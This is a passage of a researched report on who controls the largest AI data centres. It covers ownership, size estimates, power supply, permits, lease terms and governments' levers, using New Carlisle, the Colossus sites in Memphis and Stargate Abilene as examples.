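# Who controls the largest AI data centres: operators, host governments and the powers they hold

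## Frontier compute sites: who owns, runs, uses and hosts them

A frontier compute site is a data centre, or a group of neighbouring buildings, large enough to train the most capable AI models or serve them to users. In 2026, such a site has hundreds of megawatts of electrical capacity, and the largest have more than a thousand. For comparison, the city of San Diego draws about 800 megawatts on average. Developers such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta use these sites for training, the long computation that sets a model's weights (the numbers that make up the finished model), and for inference, which is running the model to answer requests.

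Few companies can afford to build at this scale, and some of the best-known developers rent nearly all the machines they use. Governments also have some control, because a site needs land, permits and a great deal of electricity, and because every company involved is subject to some country's laws. So several parties usually control a site at once, and which one matters depends on whether someone wants to switch the site off, shut out one customer, or find out what is running there.

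### What a site consists of

In 2024 St. Joseph County approved tax breaks for Amazon's campus near New Carlisle, a small town in northern Indiana. The tax breaks covered three parcels totalling 870 acres, where Amazon planned 16 data-centre buildings of about 200,000 square feet each, according to Inside INdiana Business' *Incentives approved for $11 billion Amazon data center project*. The plan later grew to 1,200 acres and 30 buildings, according to DataCenterNews' *AWS’s $11bn Indiana data centre powers Anthropic’s AI growth* (2025). Construction was about half finished in early December 2026, and about 1,100 people worked at the site, according to WVPE's *Amazon building training center for its workforce and beyond* (2026).

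A substation brings in electricity from the public grid, and rows of diesel generators provide backup if the grid fails. Amazon told ABC57's *The Real Story*, a local television report, that it has applied for permits for 911 generators across its two New Carlisle campuses. The chips turn nearly all their electricity into heat. Most large AI sites remove it with banks of fans and chillers outside the walls, but Amazon mainly uses outside air. Amazon says its St. Joseph County buildings need no cooling water from October to March and use it for a few hours on an average day from April to September.

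Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI computing from satellite images, permits and company filings, estimates in its *Methodology* that a site costs about $38 billion for each gigawatt of computing hardware. Of this, $26 billion pays for servers and networking and $12 billion for the building, land and utility works. Whoever owns the servers and networking, including the chips, therefore owns about two thirds of the site's value, while someone who owns only the land owns very little of it.

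Developers want so many chips in one place because of the network that connects them. To train a model, a developer splits one computation over many thousands of chips. Typically, each group of chips processes its own portion of the data, and all the groups must combine their results before the next step can start. This cycle repeats many times, so one slow link leaves costly hardware idle. Amazon joins 64 of its Trainium2 chips (four servers of 16) into a unit with dedicated high-speed links, and a second network connects these units within and between buildings. In 2025, Amazon announced half a million chips for Project Rainier, the group of data centres it built for Anthropic, which includes New Carlisle. That is about 7,800 such units.

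Inference is easier than training to spread across many sites, because each request needs only a small group of chips. Sites described as training sites may also run inference. Albergotti (2025), in *AWS' mega multistate AI data center is powering Anthropic's Claude*, reported that most of Rainier's chips did inference, and that Anthropic trained on some of them in the evening and paused the runs by day. His source said Rainier's buildings were in Pennsylvania, Indiana and Mississippi. Developers can train a single model across distant campuses, but Epoch AI says this is uncommon and has not yet been done at frontier scale.

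### The roles, at New Carlisle

Six parties can have a say over a site. The landowner can sell or lease the land, or refuse to. The chip owner decides who gets the chips. The operator runs them day to day, so its staff are the ones who can physically turn them off. The user is the developer whose models train or run there. The host jurisdiction is the country, state or locality where the site stands. The home jurisdiction is the country whose law binds the operator or the developer because the company is based there.

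Amazon fills most of the private roles at New Carlisle, although outsiders took some time to establish that. Data Center Dynamics recounted that a buyer using a shell company called Razor5 acquired more than 600 acres of farmland around the town in 2023, and that local press guessed the buyer was Amazon. The cover sheet of the City of South Bend's *Wastewater Services Agreement* (2024) lists a non-disclosure agreement with Amazon.com, Inc. dated 27 December 2023, about four months before Amazon announced the project. Such early contact with officials is normal in Indiana. An organiser with a consumer group told Thiele, in *Data centers*, that technology companies generally start talking to local officials months before the public hears of a project.

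Amazon Data Services, Inc., a separate legal entity within Amazon, signed the wastewater contract. It also holds the site's air permit, so Indiana deals with it as the operator. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* (2026) lists Amazon as the owner of the chips and Anthropic as their user. Amazon had also invested $8 billion in Anthropic as of 2025, according to Sherwood News.

The host jurisdiction includes several levels of government. St. Joseph County voted on the tax breaks, South Bend takes the wastewater, Indiana regulates air pollution and the electricity tariff, and the United States is the national jurisdiction. The United States is also the home jurisdiction of both Amazon and Anthropic, but a site's user can be based in a different country from the site. According to Epoch AI's data, G42, an Emirati company, owns the chips at the Stargate site in the United Arab Emirates,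 and OpenAI, an American company, uses them.

### How large the largest sites are

Two measures recur in the data. IT power is the electrical capacity, in megawatts, available to a site's computing hardware, excluding cooling. An H100-equivalent (H100e) is the computing capacity of one Nvidia H100 chip, which lets analysts add up the capacity of different makes of chip. Epoch divides a site's peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's figure, 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>. For New Carlisle that is 1.62 × 10<sup>21</sup> divided by 1.979 × 10<sup>15</sup>, or about 818,000. The H100e is a rough measure because a chip's speed on real work does not depend only on its peak specifications.

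On 6 November 2026, in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026), New Carlisle came first with about 1,037 MW of current IT power, ahead of Colossus 2 in Memphis with 946 and Stargate Abilene in Texas with 824. A later edition of Epoch AI's data hub has Colossus 2 in front:

| Site | State | Chip owner | Users | IT power (MW) | Compute (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
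| Colossus 2 | Tennessee | SpaceXAI | SpaceXAI, Cursor, Anthropic | 1,246 | 1,475,000 |
| New Carlisle | Indiana | Amazon | Anthropic | 1,037 | 818,000 |
| Stargate Abilene | Texas | Oracle | OpenAI | 824 | 1,019,000 |
| Prometheus | Ohio | Meta | Meta | 676 | 770,000 |
| Fairwater Atlanta | Georgia | Microsoft | OpenAI, Microsoft | 636 | 769,000 |

(SpaceXAI is Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX. Cursor makes a coding tool.)

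Which AI data centre is the largest depends on the measure and the date. New Carlisle has more power than Abilene but less compute, because the chips differ. On these figures, Amazon gets about 790 H100e per megawatt at New Carlisle, and Oracle gets about 1,240 at Abilene.

Uncertainty in the power estimates makes the order even less certain. Epoch estimates that 80% of its power figures are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value. That gives largely overlapping ranges of about 740 to 1,450 MW for New Carlisle, listed at 1,037 MW, and about 680 to 1,320 MW for Colossus 2, listed at 946 MW in its November entry.

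The uncertainty comes from how Epoch has to estimate capacity. Where it can see the cooling equipment from above, it counts the units, estimates each one's capacity from features such as fan number and width, and divides the total by an allowance for heat from other equipment. At a Google site in Omaha, the estimate almost exactly matched the capacity in a permit. But Epoch once mistook the air-cooled condensers at Microsoft's Wisconsin site for cooling towers and got 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size, before it found the error.

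Amazon's standard buildings have no obvious external cooling to count, so that method does not work for New Carlisle. Epoch instead uses regulatory filings, chip efficiency and news reports, and it dates each building's opening largely by a rule of thumb based on when the roof went on. The one firm check is an October 2025 statement by the head of Amazon's cloud business that about 500,000 chips were running in Indiana. The estimates for Colossus 2 are better supported, because Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* (2026) draws on a SpaceX securities filing that gives numbers of processors and megawatts.

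The order changes again when the sites are ranked by planned size. Epoch projects that in 2028 Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin will reach 2,263 MW, New Carlisle 1,925 MW, a Stargate site in New Mexico 1,750 MW and Meta's Hyperion in Louisiana 1,632 MW. It projects 1,531 MW for Colossus 2 in 2027. These projections are based on construction plans, which companies can change.

The computing capacity of the largest site has grown about 3.3 times a year since August 2024, doubling roughly every seven months. Epoch AI fitted this trend to only ten observations. When it randomly varied the data to simulate measurement error, the middle 90% of results ranged from 2.3 to 5.1 times a year, or a doubling time of roughly five to ten months. Epoch expects growth to remain uneven, with no site meaningfully larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027, when it expects growth to start catching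 up with the trend.

### Concentrated in what?

Ownership of AI computing is concentrated in a few companies. In the last quarter of 2025, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle (the "hyperscalers") owned 71% of the compute that Epoch AI tracks worldwide, up from 63% in the first quarter of 2024. Google alone owned about a quarter, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026), and all Chinese companies together owned just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or capacity rented abroad.

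Epoch AI bases these ownership figures on chip sales, company disclosures and analysts' estimates, and it assigns ownership informally. Some of the hardware it credits to a technology company may belong partly to outside investors or a joint venture. It credits rented compute to the cloud company rather than to the customer.

AI compute looks less concentrated when counted by tenant. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together had fewer than 4 million H100e at the end of 2025, about 20 to 30% of what was then operating in the world. Including the AI laboratories inside Google and Meta, the total is probably still under half. The rest is used, among other things, to choose which posts and advertisements people see, to serve smaller developers, and to run openly available models. Epoch calls these estimates more tentative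 than its usual work, which seems right because neither Google nor Meta publishes how much of its hardware its laboratory gets.

The gap between owners and users may close. OpenAI's compute grew about fourfold a year through 2025, while the world's roughly tripled each year. If OpenAI and Anthropic started with a combined 20% of the world's compute and these growth rates continued for both companies and the world, their share would double in about two and a half years. Epoch offers this as a naive illustration and doubts that chip production could support such growth for long.

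The five sites in the table are in five different US states and together account for 4.4 GW, 28% of the 15.7 GW at the 99 sites in Epoch AI's hub. Texas has 15 of the 99 sites, and Ohio and Virginia have seven each. No state government has close to a majority of the world's AI computing on its territory, but the US federal government has most of the sites Epoch tracks on its territory. The largest foreign site in Epoch AI's lists, DayOne Nusajaya in Malaysia, has 473 MW.

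Some of that American lead arises because Epoch searches the United States first. On 3 December 2026 it estimated that it covered 46% of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90% interval from 30 to 79%, so a large foreign site could be missing. But the ownership data do not depend on finding buildings, and they also point to American companies. It therefore looks safe to conclude that a rule binding the five hyperscalers would reach far more of the world's compute than a rule binding the three independent developers, and that one national government could write either rule.

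### One site as a share of the world

How much does a single site matter? New Carlisle at the end of 2025 works as an example, because there are estimates for the site and for the world at nearly the same date. (Setting the site's 818,000 H100e of late 2026 against a world total from 2025 would inflate the answer, since the world total has been growing about threefold a year.)

On 23 December 2025 New Carlisle had about 471,000 H100e. By then manufacturers had sold about 20 million H100e worldwide, but chips take time to install. If the delay is three months, about 16 million were operating, and if it is six months, about 12 million. So the site's share was

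- 471,000 / 20,000,000 = 2.4% of chips sold;
- 471,000 / 16,000,000 = 2.9% of chips operating, with a three-month delay;
- 471,000 / 12,000,000 = 3.9% of chips operating, with a six-month delay.

The estimate for the site is also uncertain, by a factor that Epoch puts at 1.3 for record-holding sites (again 80% of the time). Including this error widens the range to 1.8–5.1%, and about 3% is a fair central figure. The largest site has recently grown about as fast as the world's stock of chips, so the share held by whichever site is largest has probably not changed much.

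Switching off the New Carlisle campus at the end of 2025 would have removed only 3% of the world's computing, but it could have removed up to about 47% of Anthropic's. The second figure assumes that Anthropic was the site's only user, and it relies on Epoch's estimate that Anthropic had 1 million H100e or more at the time.

### The levers

Companies and governments exercise nearly all their power over a site through contracts, electricity, permits, export licences, government orders and physical force.

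The most ordinary means of control is the contract between the chip owner and the user, which sets how much capacity the user gets, for how long, and on what grounds either side may end the deal. Epoch notes in its methodology that data centre arrangements are often secret, and that outsiders sometimes don't know who the users are or what share each has.

Host jurisdictions have power over electricity and permits, and in Indiana these powers are fairly well documented. In February 2025 the state's utility regulator approved terms for very large electricity customers, which the local utility, Indiana Michigan Power (2025), had negotiated with Amazon, Google, Microsoft and consumer representatives. Customers covered by the terms must sign for at least 12 years. According to Utility Dive, after the first five years they may cut their contracted capacity by up to 20% without a fee if they give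 42 months' notice, but must pay an exit fee for a deeper cut. Utility Dive also reported that the regulator added a requirement that it review and approve any planned cut of more than 20%. These terms keep Amazon from walking away and leaving other customers to pay for new power lines, but they don't give Indiana the power to turn the campus off.

The air permit comes closer to one, since the diesel generators need it. In June 2026 state officials told Amazon that it had broken its permits at New Carlisle by installing two 1,600-kilowatt generators where it had approval for 1,500-kilowatt ones, starting equipment without filing a required affidavit, and letting exhaust sensors fail on four dates. The state took no legal action but reserved the option to do so if Amazon breaks its permits again, according to Parrott (2026), in *Amazon data center violates air permits in multiple ways*. Three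 months later Amazon was seeking approval for two more generators. The Indiana Department of Environmental Management's *Notice of 30-Day Period for Public Comment* (2026) invites objections and explains that people who disagree with the final decision may appeal it. It also directs complaints about zoning and noise to local officials, because the department has no authority over either.

Local officials have the most bargaining power before construction starts. When St. Joseph County's council voted 7–2 to give Amazon tax breaks worth about $1.9 billion, one dissenter pointed out that the company had already taken out eight building permits and structures were going up.

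An export licence is a government's permission to send controlled goods, software or technology to a foreign place or person. It matters little for an American company serving an American developer in Indiana, but a site abroad that needs American chips might not be built without one. The government can also attach conditions that still apply after the chips arrive.

A government order legally requires a company to stop a service, cut off a customer, hand over data or admit inspectors. The host government can issue one, and so can the company's home government, even for a site on another continent, because the company's managers and assets are within its reach. Armies and saboteurs can also use physical force, without any legal authority, to damage a building, its power supply or its cables, whoever owns them.

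Four questions make it possible to compare such different powers:

1. Who can stop the site, cut off a user or look inside?
2. On what authority?
3. With how much notice?
4. What can the affected party do about it?

Indiana's air officials have modest powers. They can act against the generators under state air rules, and they can see the engines and exhaust but not what the chips compute. Their June 2026 letter came about half a year after the sensor failures it concerned. Amazon can fix the fault or contest a decision.

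Amazon owns the chips and runs the buildings, so it has the practical means to cut Anthropic off. The contract determines whether it may do so and how much notice it would owe. Amazon also designs the chips, the servers and the software that runs on them, and boasts that it can see the whole system, but that engineering claim does not establish that it may read a customer's model weights. If cut off, Anthropic could sue, or move work to the chips it rents from Google and from Amazon at other sites. But perhaps half its capacity was on one campus at the end of 2025, so it would have had trouble finding room elsewhere.

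## Colossus in Memphis: a site owner that rents to a competitor

Amazon, Anthropic's host in Indiana, is also one of its investors, but in Memphis, Tennessee, Anthropic rents from a competitor. Since May 2026 it has rented all of Colossus 1, a data centre that Elon Musk's company xAI built for its chatbot Grok, which competes with Anthropic's Claude. xAI has since merged into SpaceX, Musk's rocket company. Musk therefore controls both machines that help serve Claude's subscribers and a product that could gain customers if Claude's service got worse.

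### How the lease came about

In February 2026 Musk had accused Claude of bias against several groups of people and called this "misanthropic and evil", according to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*. But by May Anthropic was short of computing capacity and had been limiting how much its customers could use Claude, according to Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). SpaceX had spare capacity at a large data centre.

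The companies announced the lease on 6 May. Anthropic said in *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* that it would get more than 300 megawatts of capacity, with over 220,000 Nvidia chips, within the month. It doubled the five-hour usage limits on its coding tool the same day. Musk wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed. He said he was content to lease Colossus 1 because SpaceXAI had already moved its training to the larger Colossus 2. The software developer Simon Willison (2026) collected these posts in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, where he also corrected a rumour that SpaceX was giving up on Grok.

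Another reason for the rental was that SpaceX had struggled to use Colossus 1 for its own models, according to a June Bloomberg report recounted in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026). Signals took too long to travel between Colossus 1 and two other campuses more than ten miles away, the network equipment was ageing, and the building held several generations of chip. SpaceXAI's *New Compute Partnership with Anthropic* (2026) lists the H100, the H200 and the newer GB200. Mixing them slows a training run because the fast chips wait for the slow ones, but it matters much less for inference. Tom's Hardware reported that Anthropic uses Colossus 1 for inference, so losing it would affect Claude's customers before it affected the training of new models.

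On 20 May Tom Brown, an Anthropic co-founder who runs its computing, announced that the company would also take GB200 chips in Colossus 2 during June, according to HotHardware's *Anthropic Inks Massive SpaceX Compute Deal Ahead of $2 Trillion IPO*. SpaceX was training its next model, Grok 5, in the same data centre. IBTimes UK's *Why is Anthropic Paying Elon Musk's SpaceX $1.25 Billion a Month?* quotes SpaceX telling investors that it had enough capacity for its own models and its tenants. But SpaceX also acknowledged that balancing its own needs against a customer's complicated its operations, according to Tesla Mag's *SpaceX loue 325 000 GPU à Anthropic pour 1,25 milliard par mois*.

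SpaceX has since taken other tenants. Google bought capacity, and Reflection AI, a smaller developer, agreed to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, 2026, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*).

### The terms, as each side has described them

Neither company gave a price or an end date on 6 May. The terms came out over the next six months, mainly because both companies were preparing to sell shares to the public and had to tell investors about their large commitments.

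| Account | Price | Runs to | How either side can end it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| SpaceX's first public filing, 20 May | $1.25 billion a month | May 2029 | 90 days' notice |
| Musk on X, late May | not stated | 180 days | 90 days' notice |
| SpaceX's final prospectus, 12 June | $1.25 billion a month | May 2029 | 90 days' notice, after the first three months |
| Anthropic's filing, 26 October | about $3.1 billion a month at full delivery | 2029 | 90 days' notice, after periods ending in January and March 2027 |

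Willison (2026) reproduced the passage from SpaceX's May filing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments over three years, and many people understood the deal as a three-year commitment. Musk then objected that SpaceX had agreed to a 180-day lease. He said SpaceX had asked for the short term and that "we might need it back at some point", though he promised Anthropic a reasonable way out (The Next Web, *Musk walks back the Anthropic Colossus deal to a six-month lease*).

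Musk's version is consistent with the filing, although The Next Web treated it as a contradiction. Three months in which neither company could give notice, followed by 90 days' notice, makes about 180 days, as IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk Mocks Anthropic With Chilling AI Warning* calculated. The May filing left out the initial three months, and the June prospectus included them. The agreements could run to May 2029, but under the June terms either company could have ended them by early November 2026.

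The companies changed those terms before November. *Anthropic and SpaceX*, in the finance newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), gives the clearest comparison of the filings. The June prospectus covered about 325,000 chips in the two data centres, for a total of $43.75 billion to $46.25 billion if the agreements ran their full length. A draft of Anthropic's filing that Reuters saw in September had a ceiling of $84.5 billion, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Anthropic与SpaceX签署最高845亿美元算力协议，可提前90天发通知解除* (2026). By 26 October the ceiling was $120.5 billion. Anthropic expected all the capacity to arrive in December, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s IPO filing warns of catastrophic AI risks to humanity*.

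The monthly price at full delivery, $3.1 billion, is about two and a half times the June price. In June Anthropic was to pay roughly $3,850 a month for each chip. At that rate, $3.1 billion would rent about 800,000 chips, though the number may be lower if the added chips are newer and more expensive.

The October terms also protect Anthropic for longer. As Cape Fear Advisors read them, neither company can give notice until the initial periods end in January and March 2027. Both must still give 90 days' notice, so the earliest end date is between 1 April and 1 May for one agreement and between 30 May and 29 June for the other, depending on when in the month each initial period ends. Musk had said in May that SpaceX wanted the short term, so SpaceX gave up some freedom in return for a much larger customer.

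Outsiders know the agreements mostly through such summaries. American companies must publish a contract made in the ordinary course of business if they substantially depend on it. In May the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American share sales, asked SpaceX whether it had considered filing the Anthropic agreements. SpaceX's lawyers replied that the company did not depend on them, because other customers would readily take the capacity and either party could leave on 90 days' notice without penalty. SpaceX left the agreements out of its filing.

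### The claimed right to reclaim the machines

Soon after the announcement, Musk posted that SpaceX would provide computing to AI companies taking the right steps to make their AI good for humanity, but reserved the right to "reclaim the compute if their AI engages in actions that harm humanity". Willison remarked that Musk would presumably decide what counted as harm, and called this a new kind of supply risk for Anthropic.

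It is unclear whether Musk was describing a clause in the contract. Neither company's announcement mentions such a right, and the published summaries of the terms describe only the 90-day exit. Musk may have meant a specific clause that lets SpaceX act at once, or a general ban on harmful use, which is common in cloud contracts. He may also have meant that SpaceX could give ordinary notice for this reason, or been stating an intention with no legal basis.

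The difference matters most before the initial periods end. After that, SpaceX can give 90 days' notice for any reason or none, so it would not have to show that Claude had harmed anyone. A harm clause would give SpaceX more power only if it let SpaceX cut Anthropic off before then or with less notice. In that case, Anthropic's protection until early 2027 would be weaker than the filing suggests, because how long it could rely on the lease would depend on the clause's wording and on who had the authority to interpret it.

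SpaceX's staff, like Amazon's at New Carlisle, could physically switch the machines off, even if the contract gave SpaceX no right to do so. Anthropic could sue in that case, but a lawsuit could take far longer than customers would wait for Claude to come back.

To judge whether Claude was doing harm, SpaceX would also need to know what Claude was doing. It could rely on public reports or try to look inside the machines. Anthropic keeps ownership of its models and data under the agreements, according to Tesla Mag's reading of the prospectus, so SpaceX is not entitled to treat them as its own. But SpaceX's engineers might still be technically able to read Claude's weights while the model is running on SpaceX's hardware. The companies' announcements describe no safeguards against this, although Anthropic has an obvious reason to want them because SpaceX is training a rival model.

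### What 90 days' notice is worth

If SpaceX gave notice on Colossus 1 alone, Anthropic would have 90 days to replace 300 MW. It could afford a site that size, which would cost about $11.4 billion at Epoch AI's estimate of $38 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic had $131.7 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June 2026, according to thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*.

Time is the harder constraint. xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days, according to The Tech Capital, and SpaceXAI still advertises this as a record. If Anthropic got three months' notice, even a builder that matched the record would finish a month after Anthropic had to leave, and most builders would take much longer. Anthropic attributes its recent rise in revenue per dollar of computing partly to capacity it bought 12 to 18 months ahead, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute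 goes to R&D*. If replacing Colossus 1 took that long, Anthropic would be without that capacity for nine to fifteen months.

Anthropic could close the gap sooner by renting existing machines, as it did in May, but it can't count on finding another whole data centre to rent. It got 300 MW within a month because SpaceX happened to have one that suited a tenant better than it suited SpaceX.

The money at stake on each side can be roughly estimated from the June price, $1.25 billion a month for the chips in both data centres:

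- SpaceX would lose $1.25 billion for every month that the machines stood empty.
- Anthropic earned $2.08 for each dollar it spent on computing in the second quarter of 2026. Applied to $1.25 billion, that is $2.6 billion of revenue a month. After subtracting the rent it no longer paid, Anthropic would be $1.35 billion a month worse off.

SpaceX would lose $3.75 billion if it took three months to find new tenants, while Anthropic would lose about $12 billion if it went nine months without a replacement. To lose as much, SpaceX would have to leave the machines empty for almost ten months.

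This calculation probably overstates Anthropic's lost revenue. Serving customers took at most 27% of its computing bill in the first half of 2026, and most of the rest went to training, research and internal use. Anthropic says it runs all its computing as one shared resource, so it could move chips from research to customers and keep most of its income. It would then fall behind in developing new models, a serious loss but one that is hard to value in dollars. The ratio also doesn't work for the October terms, because applying it to $3.1 billion gives $6.4 billion a month, more than the $5.6 billion a month Anthropic took in from all its customers in the third quarter.

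Anthropic spent an average of about $1.5 billion a month on all its computing in the first half of 2026. The SpaceX agreements alone, at $1.25 billion a month, nearly matched that.

### Who needs whom

The notice clause applies to both companies, and by the autumn SpaceX had a lot to lose if Anthropic used it. One unnamed customer provided 34.5%, or about $5 billion, of SpaceX's third-quarter revenue of $14.6 billion. Bloomberg reported, citing a person familiar with the matter, that the customer was Anthropic. SpaceX's AI division made an operating profit of $431 million that quarter. Without the $5 billion, and with the same costs, it would have lost about $4.6 billion. The division was also spending heavily on new sites and invested $16.4 billion in the quarter.

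In June, SpaceX's lawyers said the shortage of computing would make it easy to replace Anthropic. They were arguing that SpaceX need not publish the contracts, so they had reason to make Anthropic sound replaceable. At the time, Anthropic was due to pay $1.25 billion a month, as much as eight tenants the size of Reflection AI. To match $3.1 billion a month, SpaceX would need more than twenty such tenants. Only a few companies, such as Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, could plausibly take so much space at once.

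SpaceX could use the machines for Grok instead of finding a tenant. This looks more likely for the newer chips in Colossus 2 than for Colossus 1, given the trouble SpaceX had there. But Grok would have to earn a great deal to make up for the lost rent.

Anthropic has other suppliers. When it announced the lease, it listed an agreement with Amazon for up to 5 gigawatts (GW), including nearly 1 GW of new capacity by the end of 2026, and another with Google and the chip company Broadcom for 5 GW, starting in 2027. If Amazon's gigawatt arrived evenly between May and December, replacing Colossus 1's 300 MW would take about two and a half months of deliveries. By that measure, losing the site would delay Anthropic's growth but not cripple it. Anthropic already trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it can move work more easily than a company tied to one kind of chip.

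But Anthropic told investors that demand for Claude had consistently exceeded its available computing capacity, so it already has plans for the machines it has on order. Amazon's new gigawatt could replace Colossus 1 only if Anthropic gave up the additional customers or research it had planned to support with that capacity.

Long-term totals also make Anthropic look less dependent on SpaceX than it will be in 2027. The $120.5 billion is about 13% of the $900.9 billion in commitments that Anthropic disclosed in November, almost all of them for computing and infrastructure. But Anthropic would spend it in about three years. Its commitment to Amazon, at least $110 billion over ten years, averages $0.9 billion a month, less than a third of what it expects to pay SpaceX once everything is delivered. (Amazon's payments may well rise over the decade, and the commitment is a minimum.)

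The clause gives more power to whichever company can replace the other faster. While computing is scarce, that is SpaceX, because it can find another tenant more easily than Anthropic can find other machines. In a glut, Anthropic could choose among other suppliers, and SpaceX would be left with expensive chips that lose value every month.

For now a sudden eviction looks unlikely, because it would cost SpaceX about a third of its revenue and show every other tenant that Musk might do the same to them. The clause is more useful for bargaining. From early 2027 SpaceX could tell Anthropic to accept a higher price or leave in 90 days, and Anthropic could demand a lower price by threatening to leave. It would be in SpaceX's interest to make its threat just before Anthropic launched a model, when a gap in computing capacity would hurt Anthropic most.

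The companies seem to be growing more dependent on each other. Musk said on 18 November that Anthropic was extremely likely to keep renting and would most likely want another 10 GW, according to IBTimes UK's *SpaceX in Mad Dash to Finish New Data Centres*. Anthropic has announced no such agreement. SpaceX had a total of 1.7 GW at the end of September and expected 2.5 to 3 GW by the end of the year, so it would have to build most of the capacity first. Musk said he would be surprised to have less than 13 GW by the end of 2027. If SpaceX gets close to that, it will have less need to take machines back for Grok and more need for a tenant large enough to use them.

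Anthropic has also begun to lease chips directly and have other companies house and run them in dedicated buildings, according to IBTimes UK. The lease gives Anthropic a better claim to the chips if it has a dispute with the building's owner, but it would still need another site with enough power to run them.

### The turbines

People who live near the site have tried another way to influence it, through its electricity supply. Amazon's diesel generators in Indiana are for emergencies, but xAI installed gas turbines in Memphis to power the data centre itself. An order to stop the turbines could take chips offline unless SpaceX could get enough electricity from the grid.

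According to Willison, the turbines first ran without pollution controls and without permits under the Clean Air Act, the main federal law on air pollution. xAI avoided the permit requirement by classing them as temporary. Willison also pointed to reports linking the turbines to a rise in hospital admissions. Such a rise is hard to attribute to one source of pollution where the air was already bad, but residents had good reason to want the review that normally comes with a permit.

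In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, sued xAI over unpermitted turbines. The plaintiffs said xAI was running 46 turbines with permits for only 15, according to a May report by Inc. Russia. xAI replied that mobile generators, which stay on their trailers, need no permit under state law. The federal Environmental Protection Agency disagreed and said xAI was violating emissions requirements.

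The dispute is over whether a turbine counts as mobile because it could be moved, or fixed because it stays in one place and powers a building. If xAI is right, an operator can build a power station from trailer-mounted turbines and start it before local people have a chance to object. The plaintiffs' reading would mean that 31 of the 46 turbines lacked required permits.

The two Colossus data centres span Tennessee and Mississippi, so SpaceX has to deal with regulators in both states as well as the federal agency. Residents can appeal to more than one authority, but a permit decision in one state does not necessarily stop turbines in the other. The lawsuit could bypass the regulators, because a court can order a company to stop even when state officials are willing to let it continue.

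The suit was still unresolved in May, when SpaceX warned investors in its prospectus that a court order against the turbines or the loss of permits could harm its AI business. It also planned to spend $2.8 billion on more turbines over three years, perhaps $2 billion of it on mobile ones. SpaceX evidently thought it was more likely to win, settle or get permits than to have a court make the machines useless.

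A court order would also affect Anthropic, although the NAACP sued only xAI. Anthropic could lose computing capacity because of how its landlord generates power, and the 90-day clause would not protect it if a judge set an earlier date. Anthropic could have made its lease conditional on permits for every turbine. Andy Masley, who usually defends data centres against environmental criticism, wrote that he would not run his computing at this one. When Anthropic announced the lease, it repeated a promise to cover any rise in household electricity prices caused by its American data centres, but it made no promise about air quality in Memphis.

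## Stargate Abilene and the Texas grid: a state's power over electricity

Opponents of the Memphis turbines went to court after xAI had started them. Texas can act earlier, because a large data centre needs approval before it connects to the public grid. Since 2025 the state has also had specific powers to make large sites cut their consumption when electricity runs short. In August 2026 Governor Greg Abbott ordered state agencies to stop approving new data centre connections until they had audited the projects in the queue.

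Stargate Abilene, in west Texas, was running by then. It uses grid electricity and also generates some of its own, so it is a useful example of how much control the grid gives a state and how an operator might avoid that control.

### The site and its power supply

Abilene is the most advanced of seven American sites in Stargate, a $500 billion construction programme involving OpenAI, the cloud company Oracle and the investment company SoftBank, according to Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate* (2026). Lancium found the land and provides the power infrastructure, according to Robb's *Stargate Attracts More Funding for Texas-Sized AI Factory* (2025). Crusoe designs, builds and operates the data centre, and its chief executive said Crusoe would own the site through a joint venture (AIM Research's *Crusoe Begins Phase Two of $15 Billion AI Data Center Buildout*). Oracle owns the chips and OpenAI uses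 them. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* puts the capital cost at $31.2 billion.

Epoch's estimate of 824 MW of IT power assumes that all eight buildings are running. On 10 September 2026 Oracle told investors it had delivered six, which Epoch converts to 618 MW. *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Epoch thinks the last two came online around 1 November, but that Oracle hasn't confirmed it. Epoch has counted buildings too early in the past. In April it counted four as running, then went back to two after an Oracle post implied that only 200 MW was in operation, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

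The campus needs about 1,200 MW at full load, including cooling and other equipment. Crusoe powers it from the grid and a 300 MW gas plant on the site. Crusoe's chief data centre officer said in September that the plant supplements limited utility power while the company waits for more grid capacity (Saxena, 2026, *Denser Racks and Grid Delays Force an Infrastructure Rethink*). Cleanview, which tracks data centres and power projects, worked out from satellite images that the turbines took 13 months to build and were ready in January 2026.

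If Abilene lost its grid connection, the turbines could supply a quarter of its full load, enough for about two of the eight buildings. According to Epoch AI, data centres of this kind typically use 60–80% of their capacity on average, which would be 720–960 MW here, so the turbines could cover 31–42% of that demand. These figures assume that the plant can run without the grid and that Crusoe can choose which machines to keep on. Crusoe has ordered 29 turbines of one model, totalling nearly 1,000 MW, without specifying where they will go. Cleanview suggests that most or all could be for Abilene, in which case the campus could meet its typical demand without the grid.

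### How a large site gets connected

The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) runs the grid that serves most of the state, and the Public Utility Commission regulates it. Many of the rules for large customers come from the Texas Legislature's *Senate Bill 6*, which took effect on 20 June 2025, according to BillTrack50. Its connection standards apply when a customer requests a new or larger connection that would take the total load at one site above 75 MW. Abilene's full load is 16 times that threshold, which the commission can lower but not raise.

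A developer goes through roughly these steps:

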